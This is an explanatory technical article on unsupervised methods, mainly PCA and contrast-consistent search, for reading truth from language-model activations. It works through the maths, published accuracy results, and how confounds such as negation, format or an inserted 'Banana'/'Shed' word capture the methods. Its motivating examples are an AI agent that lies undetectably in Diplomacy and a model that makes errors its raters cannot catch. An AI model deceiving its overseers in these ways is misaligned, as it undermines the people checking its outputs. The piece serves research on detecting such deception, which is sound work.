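# When unsupervised directions in model activations track safety properties and when they track confounds

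## What unsupervised methods look for in activations

Each layer of an artificial neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as input. Researchers can record these activations and search them for properties that the output may not reveal, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true or whether the prompt is malicious. Unsupervised methods do this without examples that people have labeled as true or false, harmful or harmless. They rely on structure in the activations, most often on whatever varies most from one input to the next. The property the user wants to detect is the target property, and a confound is any other property that the method may find instead, such as the topic or format of the text.

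### Activations, directions and labelled probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. An activation has 768 entries in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a unit vector in that space. To project an activation onto a direction, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products, which gives a single number called the score. If true statements score high along some direction and false statements score low, that direction separates the two. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that models represent concepts as directions. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) stress in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*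 that it remains a hypothesis, since researchers have found features that no single direction captures.

Researchers ordinarily find a direction with a labelled probe. They collect activations for inputs with known labels and fit a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the activation's entries, to predict the label. The probe's accuracy on fresh inputs measures how well a linear readout can recover the property, so researchers often use it as the upper bound for unsupervised methods. High accuracy does not establish that the network uses the property. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that even randomly initialised networks make many properties of their inputs linearly readable, and that evidence of use requires intervening on the activations.

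Scores are often evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. An AUROC of 100% is a perfect ordering, and 50% is no better than guessing. At 10%, the score separates the two groups well but in reverse, with positives usually scoring lower. AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on how rare the positives are, so it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is in practice. For example, if 1% of prompts are malicious and a threshold catches 90% of them while flagging 10% of the harmless ones, the user gets eleven false alarms for every malicious prompt caught.

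### Why do without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) starts from the premise that human judgement is unreliable. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat human misconceptions, and a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that raters cannot detect. A probe trained on labels from the same people can learn their mistakes too.

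People already do measurably worse than models on some tasks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right on 60% of the test examples. The paper's method, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, reached 80% without human labels, as high as training on the correct answers.

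Labels also specify which property to look for. Wen and colleagues built a task that shows this. They paired poems so that only one of each pair mentioned the sun, defined that one as the better poem, and told the model only to judge which was better. Their method did no better than guessing, because the model's notion of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Without labels, a method can return only what already stands out, which may not be the target property.

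### Principal components and the p(1−p)D² formula

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation from every sample and finds the direction along which the samples vary most, called the first principal component (PC1). PC2 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to PC1, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Using PCA to find meaningful structure assumes that high variance is a sign of it, and Ning and colleagues note that this assumption may fail.

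The salience of a property is the share of the total variance that it accounts for. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measure it by predicting the activations from the property's value alone and recording how much of the variance the prediction explains. For a property with two values the amount has a simple form. Let p be the prevalence, the share of samples that have the property, and let D be the distance between the average activation of the samples with it and the average of those without. The overall average lies on the line between the two class averages, at distance (1−p)D from the first and pD from the second. The property's contribution to the variance is the mean squared distance from the overall average when every sample sits at its own class average:

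p·(1−p)²D² + (1−p)·p²D² = p(1−p)D² · [(1−p) + p] = p(1−p)D²

All of this variance lies along the line that joins the class averages. The total variance also includes the spread within the classes. *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) gives the same decomposition and a condition under which PCA works as a classifier. PC1 lines up with the difference between the classes when the largest within-class variance in any direction is negligible compared with D². A confound breaks that condition because it creates a large spread within the classes of the target property.

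Suppose half of a set of statements are true and half are in capital letters, with all four combinations equally common. The distance D between group means is 4 for format and 2 for truth, the two differences lie in perpendicular directions, and other variation is negligible. Format contributes 0.25 × 16 = 4 to the variance and truth contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1. The variance along a direction at angle θ from the format axis is 4cos²θ + sin²θ, which is largest at θ = 0, so PC1 is the format direction. Statements in capitals score +2 on PC1 and those in ordinary text score −2. True and false statements are equally common at both values, so the AUROC for truth is 50%. On PC2, every true statement scores +1 and every false one scores −1, so the AUROC is 100%. A probe trained on truth labels would easily find PC2, but more unlabelled data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the format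 direction more precise.

The failure is harder to notice when capitalisation correlates with truth. If three quarters of the capitalised statements are true and three quarters of the others are false, PC1 tilts about 17 degrees towards truth, but capitalisation still determines the sign of every score. Splitting the statements at zero therefore separates true from false with 75% accuracy, and a researcher could easily mistake PC1 for a weak truth detector.

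Prevalence matters as much as separation. The factor p(1−p) peaks at 0.25 for a balanced property and falls almost in proportion to p once the property is rare:

| Prevalence | p(1−p) | Variance contributed at D = 2 | D needed to contribute 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.040 | 10.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.0040 | 31.6 |

A property found in 1% of samples needs about five times the separation of one found in half of them to contribute as much variance. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets often hide both difficulties because they have balanced classes and no feature more salient than truth.

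Trained networks behave like the toy example. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two properties of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks reported both perfectly on held-out data. Yet *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy property explained more than half of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no sign of the hard one. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The separation D therefore depends partly on how and when the network learned a property, and is a poor guide to how much that property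 matters for the output.

Burns and colleagues raise a more basic objection to relying on variance. Multiplying the activations along a direction by ten in one layer and dividing the next layer's weights on that direction by ten would leave the network's behavior unchanged, but PCA might return a different PC1.

### What dominates raw language-model activations

The largest variance in raw language-model activations often has little to do with the content of the text. Ning and colleagues measured the length of activation vectors in GPT-2 Large and LLaMa-7B on passages from old books and found large spikes at the first token. A few such outliers can hide the structure among the other points in a PCA plot.

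*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The paper attributes this to massive activations, extreme values in a few entries at a few token positions, which cause other tokens in the text to attend to those positions. Leaving out the first position cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

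In the same work, Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 score of every Llama-3.1-8B activation with the overall average, and the model's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they instead used the average for each activation's token position, the loss stayed at 2.60. The model's predictions therefore depend on PC1, but PC1 varies with token position and hardly at all with the content of the text.

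Token frequency also strongly affects activations, though in other places. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links a few extreme entries in the older models BERT and RoBERTa to token frequency. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that extreme entries in the last layer of many modern models help to predict frequent words. In the middle layers of eight models that Delisle and Tan tested, PC1 accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in token frequency but 17% to 26% of the variation in position. The dominant direction depends on the layer and on which tokens a researcher includes. Researchers often read only the last token of each prompt, which removes much of the variation in position but not the variation in format and topic.

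### Contrast pairs and their normalisation

Another remedy is to design the data so that little except the target property can vary. A contrast pair completes the same question with two opposite answers, one true and one false, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". In contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues record the activation at the last token of each completion and train a probe, without labels, to give the two completions confident probabilities that sum to one. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes explicit that CCS with a linear probe still assumes that one direction carries the feature.

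The two members of a contrast pair differ in their last word as well as in whether they are true, and Canavan and colleagues expect the word to account for most of the raw difference. Burns and colleagues remove this part of the difference by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. This normalisation gives both groups an average of zero, so the separation D between the two answer words is zero, and so is the variance the word contributes, p(1−p)D².

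The subtraction preserves variance due to truth only if each group contains both true and false members. If "Yes" is the correct answer to a share q of the questions, the remaining variance due to truth is q(1−q)D². With D = 2, this variance is 1 when q is one half and 0.04 when q is 99%. When every correct answer is "Yes", the subtraction removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

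Taking the difference between the two activations in a pair removes any shift they share. If capital letters shift both activations by the same amount, the format's contribution to the variance drops from 4 to 0. Truth makes the difference point one way when "Yes" is correct and the other way when "No" is, so the separation doubles from 2 to 4 and a balanced truth property contributes 4 to the variance instead of 1. Pair-difference PCA, which Burns and colleagues call CRC-TPC, takes the first principal component of these differences and classifies each question by whether its score is above or below zero.

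The cancellation removes only what the two members of a pair share. Any other property that flips with the answer remains, such as whether the answer agrees with an opinion quoted in the question. Not all unsupervised methods use pairs. Clustering also works on single activations, as do sparse dictionaries, which rebuild each activation from a few of many learned directions.

### Choosing a sign, a layer and a threshold

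A direction and its exact opposite have the same variance, so PCA cannot determine which end means "true" or "harmful". CCS has the same ambiguity. Published evaluations usually use labels to choose the sign. Burns and colleagues take the better of the two possible accuracies on the test set, and Canavan and colleagues take the sign with the higher AUROC. This requires little label information if the direction is good. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, a majority vote over five correctly labelled examples picks the right sign in 99% of cases.

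Burns and colleagues also describe a way to determine the sign without labels. If two statements fall into different clusters, one of them is false, so the compound statement "both are true" must be false, and the cluster where it lands is the false one. This method requires that the model handle such compounds correctly and that the clusters reflect truth. If they reflect capital letters instead, the method will still label one cluster true and the other false.

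Choosing the layer can introduce more information about the correct answers than choosing the sign does. Canavan and colleagues use the layer where CCS performs best on an unmodified set of mathematics problems, which they can only identify using the correct answers. Picking the best result in this way raises scores even when no direction predicts the answers better than chance. On 100 balanced test examples, random guessing averages 50% accuracy, but the better of the two signs averages about 54%. The best result over 32 layers and both signs would average roughly 62% if the layers' errors were independent.

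The same holds for the number of principal components that a detector keeps and for the threshold above which it raises an alarm. AUROC is computed across all thresholds, so it doesn't settle which one a detector should use in practice. A sensible choice depends on the prevalence, which the user of an unlabelled dataset seldom knows.

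## Contrast-consistent search on yes/no questions

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in December 2022 as a way to recover knowledge from a language model's activations even when its answers are unreliable. They gave the example of an AI agent that learns to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to one another. The agent might lie in ways that people can't detect while its activations still represent whether it is lying. Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable way to test the method on lying models, so they tested it on ordinary questions with known answers.

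The method relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to behave this way. If they were right, searching for a direction that is consistent under negation would find truth without labels. Most of the later dispute is about whether this assumption holds and how much of the method's accuracy depends on it.

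### The algorithm and its loss

CCS starts from the normalised activations of a set of contrast pairs. A linear probe turns each activation x into a probability that the completion is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each entry of the activation, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only θ and b, not the language model.

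Let p⁺ be the probability that the probe assigns to the "Yes" completion and p⁻ the probability that it assigns to the "No" completion. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, so a probe could minimise it by outputting 0.5 for everything. The confidence term penalises that solution because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The consistency term is still needed, because a probe could minimise the confidence term alone by outputting 0 for everything.

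If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency term is (0.9 + 0.2 − 1)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. Other pairs of probabilities compare as follows:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
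| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Swapping the probe's outputs for the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, such as 0.9 and 0.2, leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can't determine the sign of the direction. The loss also rewards extreme answers. A probe that moves from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers its loss from 0.16 to almost zero, however uncertain the language model is. The probe's outputs are therefore a poor measure of the model's confidence.

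To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5. In the example, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the version with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels.

### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten public datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review is positive, naming the topic of a news article, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing a story's ending and answering general yes/no questions. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced the labels, trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They phrased each task in about nine ways and read the activations from the last layer.

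Burns and colleagues mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot prompting, which asks the question without worked examples and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Because models are often biased toward one answer whatever the question, they also used a calibrated version that shifts the threshold until each answer is chosen half the time. This suits their data because they had balanced the labels. The table gives accuracy in percent and omits T0, whose training included nine of the ten datasets.

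| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Pair-difference PCA | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by four points on average, and it beat uncalibrated prompting, which scored 62.8%, by more than eight. Much of the four-point lead comes from T5, and the lead averages less than two points across the other four models. CCS also benefited from having its sign chosen using the test labels. The probe trained on labels scored 12.5 points higher than CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the answers that CCS missed.

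Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Zero-shot accuracy fell substantially only for UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering. It dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the closest the experiments come to a model whose activations encode the correct answer when its output is wrong. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The unusual prompt may have lowered accuracy without the model imitating the false answers.

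The transfer results are better evidence that CCS found something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A quirk of the Amazon reviews would be unlikely to help on other tasks, such as judging story endings.

CCS's accuracy varies widely between datasets. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, repeated the experiment on five of the datasets. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. On encoder activations, CCS reached 94% on Amazon reviews and 92% on film reviews, but 53% on news topics and 52% on both sentence entailment and BoolQ, a set of general yes/no questions. A labelled probe averaged 88% over the same five datasets, so even if it was perfect on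 both kinds of review, it must have averaged at least 80% on the three where CCS was close to guessing. The encoder therefore represented the answers on those three datasets too, but CCS found a direction that tracked something other than the answers.

On BoolQ, CCS scored 52% using UnifiedQA's encoder activations and 98% using its decoder activations. UnifiedQA had been trained on BoolQ, which may have made the right answers unusually prominent in the decoder. Fry and colleagues found that the probe's outputs looked much more confident on the encoder, so anyone relying on confidence to choose between the two without labels would have chosen the encoder, despite its lower accuracy.

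CCS accuracy is also uneven on the newer Llama-2-7B. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* reports accuracies from 54% to 100% across nine datasets for a middle layer of the model.

### How much the loss function contributes

Pair-difference PCA has no consistency or confidence term, yet its average accuracy was only 1.1 points below that of CCS. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that looks for a direction along which the pair differences form two tight clusters, much as linear discriminant analysis does with labelled data. It came equally close, averaging 70.2%. Both methods reached more than 98% of CCS's accuracy, so most of that accuracy must come from the contrast pairs, which all three methods use.

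The algebra makes the similarity less surprising. Fry and colleagues show that CCS answers "Yes" whenever

θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) > 0

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalised activations of the two completions. The constant b cancels. CCS thus classifies a question by projecting the pair difference onto a direction and checking the sign, exactly as pair-difference PCA does. The methods differ only in how they choose the direction.

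Even there they want similar things. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the scores of the two completions along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so the variance of their difference, which PCA maximises, is

E[(s⁺ − s⁻)²] = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms on the right grow when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on pair differences therefore favours confident and consistent directions without any special loss.

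CCS and pair-difference PCA find different directions. Fry and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.17, compared with 0.78 between CCS probes from different random starts. They attribute the low similarity to the sigmoid in CCS. If both scores in a pair are large and positive, the sigmoid turns both into probabilities near 1 and the difference between them disappears. CCS therefore avoids directions along which the midpoint of the pair varies a lot, while PCA ignores the midpoint. A simple loss that trades off the difference within pairs against the variation in their midpoints came much closer to the CCS direction, with a similarity of 0.63.

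Avoiding such directions did not make CCS more accurate than PCA. Across the models and datasets that Fry and colleagues used, CCS averaged 71% accuracy and PCA averaged 73%. Their own loss reached 76% when they used labels to set its trade-off. They conclude that the form of the loss is not essential and that the method's success comes from the paired data.

### Random probes and many probes

Fry and colleagues also tried random directions, which averaged 64%. On GPT-Neo, random directions did slightly better than CCS, at 56% against 55%. A few months earlier, Roger's (2023) blog post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* had made this comparison using untrained probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. Roger kept only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90%, and found that random probes averaged about 75% on some of the easy ones.

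Choosing the better sign on the test labels accounts for part of this, since it turns a direction that is right 25% of the time into one that is right 75% of the time. But a random direction can be so far from 50% only if truth is very salient in the pair differences. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction captures only a small part of the separation between true and false, and an equally small part of everything else. If truth is balanced and accounts for a share s of the variance, and the rest is bell-shaped and spread over many directions, the average accuracy of a random direction with the better sign is

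1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

A salience of one tenth gives 60%, and a salience of one half gives 75%. On the easy datasets, truth may therefore have accounted for about half of the variance in the pair differences, which is so much that few methods would fail to detect it.

Roger then asked whether CCS finds a unique direction. Roger trained one probe, then another constrained to be perpendicular to the first, and continued until there were 20 mutually perpendicular probes. Average accuracy fell only slightly. For UnifiedQA, the first probe trained on all datasets together reached 92%, and the second reached 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that identifying the one that matches the model's beliefs could be hard.

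Another of Roger's experiments complicates this conclusion. Removing the single direction that connects the average true activation to the average false one reduced both CCS and labelled probes to chance accuracy. Roger gave a toy example that fits both results. Suppose every true statement sits at the point (1, 1, ..., 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, ..., −1). Each coordinate separates true from false perfectly, so there are as many perpendicular probes as dimensions, but removing the diagonal direction removes all the difference between the two points.

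Collin Burns replied in the comments, agreeing with most of the findings and with the advice to compare CCS against random probes. Burns stressed that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth, and took the success of random directions as more evidence that truth is salient. Burns also doubted that random directions would do as well on most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA was trained to answer questions and film reviews are easy. Burns disagreed with Roger about the 20 probes, arguing that they may all sort statements in the same way because many different planes can separate two distinct clusters in a high-dimensional space. Burns counts probes that give the same answers as one truth-like feature.

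On Roger's datasets, the probes were accurate enough that they had to agree on most questions. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 17% of yes/no questions. These datasets were not built to test whether the probes would still agree where the truth differs from what most people believe.

Roger also measured the CCS loss, which tests the original theory more directly. On new examples it was sometimes above 0.20, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. The probes often called both members of a pair true or both false, but they still tended to give the correct one a higher probability, so the final answer was usually right. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that users can always add the questions they care about to the unlabelled training data. That is a fair defence of CCS as a clustering method, but consistency can't explain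 why a probe answers correctly when its answers are inconsistent.

Roger also found that the accuracy of CCS on GPT-J depended on how the prompt ended. Adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate on last-layer activations, but did not affect probes trained with labels. Accuracy fell less when the activations came from eight layers before the last. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of a model like GPT-J mostly holds what it needs to predict the next word.

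### Sentences and their negations

Each pair in these experiments repeats a long question or review and changes the answer at the end, so the pairs are not negations in the everyday sense. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried pairs closer to the original idea, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They used LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta with 33 billion parameters, and statements about science and companies.

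| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain sentence | Average output, negated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The probes satisfied the loss almost perfectly but were nearly useless for detecting truth. In the last and fourth-from-last layers, they had learned to detect negation, giving nearly every plain sentence a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated sentence a probability close to 0, although only about half of each kind were true. In the eighth-from-last layer, they had learned some other property that satisfied the loss but was unrelated to truth.

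Levinstein and Herrmann applied normalisation, which should have prevented the probes from detecting the negation. It probably failed because the probes in the table were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units. Subtracting the averages stops a linear probe from giving the two groups different average scores on the training data, but a nonlinear probe can still use other differences, such as a wider spread in one group. The table is therefore weaker evidence against the linear probes that Burns and colleagues used. However, Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings, and accuracy never rose above 57%.

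Training with labels did not solve the problem of negation either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled plain statements about other topics. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on plain scientific statements, but 37% to 41% accurate on negated ones. On the negated statements, the probes' classifications matched the truth of the original sentence, without the "not", about 60% of the time.

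Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no coherence test of this kind can single out truth. For example, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also sum to one. However, CCS applies the same probe to a statement and its negation, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would give 0 to both a little-known truth and its negation, and the consistency term would penalise it heavily. A probe for "most people believe this" would still pass the test wherever people have a settled opinion, since those who accept a statement reject its negation. Other researchers later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss.

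### What the pairs held constant

If consistency does not pick out truth, CCS and its simpler relatives must have worked as well as they did for another reason. Fry and colleagues plotted individual activations from a small T5 model on BoolQ and found that true and false completions did not form separate clusters, and that a threshold along the CCS direction did not divide them cleanly. The information that distinguished them was in the difference between the activations for the two completions of the same question, where the topic and wording of the prompt cancel.

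*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that every training set in the original experiments had equal numbers of each answer, and reports that CCS can fail when the numbers are unequal. This fits the formula q(1−q)D² for the variance due to truth that remains after normalisation. The sign, at least, can be chosen without labels. Bashkansky et al. (2023) did this in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, using a method based on compound statements that Burns and colleagues had proposed but not implemented.

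Truth was salient here largely because of how Burns and colleagues built the data. On the easy datasets, the two members of each pair differed in little except whether the answer was right.

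## Distracting words and opinions inserted into prompts

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added random words and other people's opinions to prompts, which gave unsupervised methods a property other than truth to detect. They also proved that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss. In most of their tests on film reviews, the methods detected the added property instead of truth.

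### Any yes/no property can satisfy the loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be the correct answer, or whether the question has an even number of letters. Theorem 1 states that some probe has a CCS loss of zero and gives exactly the answers h(q). The proof constructs the probe directly:

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

Substituting these values into the two terms of the loss and into the formula for the final answer gives

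consistency = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

answer = ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] = ½[h + h] = h

Theorem 1 covers only perfect probes, but real probes have some loss, so Theorem 2 extends the result to them. For any probe and any other set of answers g, there is a second probe that has the same loss but answers according to g. The second probe is the first with both outputs changed to one minus their value wherever its answer differs from g.

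For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum goes from 0.1 above 1 to 0.1 below it, so the squared error stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it is lower when an output is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an unintended quirk. They replace the term, in their experiments too, with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 in both cases. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe's answers are true, since a probe with any other answers could have the same loss.

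The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. A linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling of the training set, because the 600 pairs that Burns and colleagues typically trained on give only 1,200 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But its answers will carry over to new questions only if the activations encode the property being labelled. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that the burden of proof is on those who expect linear probes to find knowledge without also finding many other things.

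### "Banana" and "Shed"

The experiments used T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions), and DeepMind's larger Chinchilla-70B. Farquhar and colleagues took activations from the encoder output of the two T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the CCS run with the lowest loss.

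They tested k-means clustering on the pair differences as well as CCS and pair-difference PCA. With two clusters, k-means places two centres at random, assigns each difference to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of the differences assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It performed much like PCA throughout.

The default prompt showed a film review from IMDb followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. The modified prompt added a word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. The positive and negative versions of each review's prompt received the same word. On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods were accurate on the default prompts, but on the modified prompts their accuracy at judging sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high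 accuracy. CCS results varied between runs that differed only in the probe's starting weights. A substantial number of runs separated the two words perfectly, while others scored much lower.

A plot of the first three principal components showed clear groups for the two words and fainter ones for the review's sentiment. Chinchilla still represented sentiment, but sentiment no longer dominated the pair differences.

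The effect depended on the dataset and the model. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, Chinchilla's PC1 still tracked the correct choice and PC2 tracked the added word. PCA and k-means therefore still found the correct choice, while CCS found either the correct choice or the added word, depending on the seed. T5-11B behaved like Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, with lower accuracy. On DBpedia, T5-11B's label-free probes were at chance, although a labelled probe solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues measured the labelled probe on its own training data, which makes that comparison less informative. The added word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, although some CCS runs still found it.

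The test is also unusually harsh because Farquhar and colleagues read the activation at the last token, which in the modified prompts is the distracting word. Few real datasets contain anything so conspicuous, though Canavan and colleagues later found similar failures with naturally occurring properties such as political leaning.

### Why the distractor survives subtraction

These results are possible because "Banana" can change the activation differently after "positive" than after "negative". Both members of a pair end in "Banana", so taking the difference cancels whatever they share, but this interaction between the distractor and the answer remains.

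Suppose a model uses three perpendicular directions. The first records the answer word (+1 for "positive", −1 for "negative"), the second records the added word (+1 for "Banana", −1 for "Shed"), and the third records the product of the two. There are four kinds of prompt:

| Answer word | Added word | Answer direction | Distractor direction | Interaction direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | +1 | +1 | +1 |
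| negative | Banana | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| positive | Shed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| negative | Shed | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Normalisation subtracts the average "positive" activation, (+1, 0, 0), from the "positive" rows and the average "negative" activation, (−1, 0, 0), from the "negative" rows. This sets the answer component to zero in every row and leaves the other two components unchanged. Subtracting the "negative" member of each pair from the "positive" one then gives (0, 0, +2) for "Banana" pairs and (0, 0, −2) for "Shed" pairs. The distractor component cancels, but the sign of the interaction component still identifies the added word.

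CCS can also use the interaction. Along that direction, the two members of a "Banana" pair score +1 and −1, and those of a "Shed" pair score −1 and +1. A steep linear probe turns scores of +1 into probabilities near 1 and scores of −1 into probabilities near 0. This is the probe from Theorem 1, with h equal to 1 for "Banana".

Correctness remains after subtraction for the same reason. It is an interaction between the answer word and the review's sentiment, because whether "positive" is correct depends on the review. Suppose correctness has its own direction, with values of +0.5 and −0.5. The pair differences along it are +1 and −1, with a variance of 1, while the differences along the distractor's interaction are +2 and −2, with a variance of 4. PC1 then separates "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly but classifies sentiment with 50% accuracy, and PC2 captures correctness.

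Subtracting a single average for each answer word can't remove the distractor's interaction with the answer word, even if repeated. Subtracting separate averages for "Banana" and "Shed" prompts would remove it, and the later method of cluster normalisation uses this idea.

### XORs of unrelated features

In the example, the interaction is −1 when exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" is present, which makes it an exclusive or (XOR). The explanation works only if real models have a direction for XOR, and there is no obvious reason why they should. If a model used only the first two directions, the four kinds of prompt would form the corners of a square. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, so a linear probe for XOR could classify at most three of the four correctly, or 75%.

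The interpretability researcher Sam Marks initially doubted the results for this reason. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied in the comments on the blog post that language models do represent such XORs linearly. Marks set out to disprove this and described his test in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024). He took 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negated ones, and put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then used labels to train probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. The probes detected this almost perfectly, although the model has no apparent use for the property.

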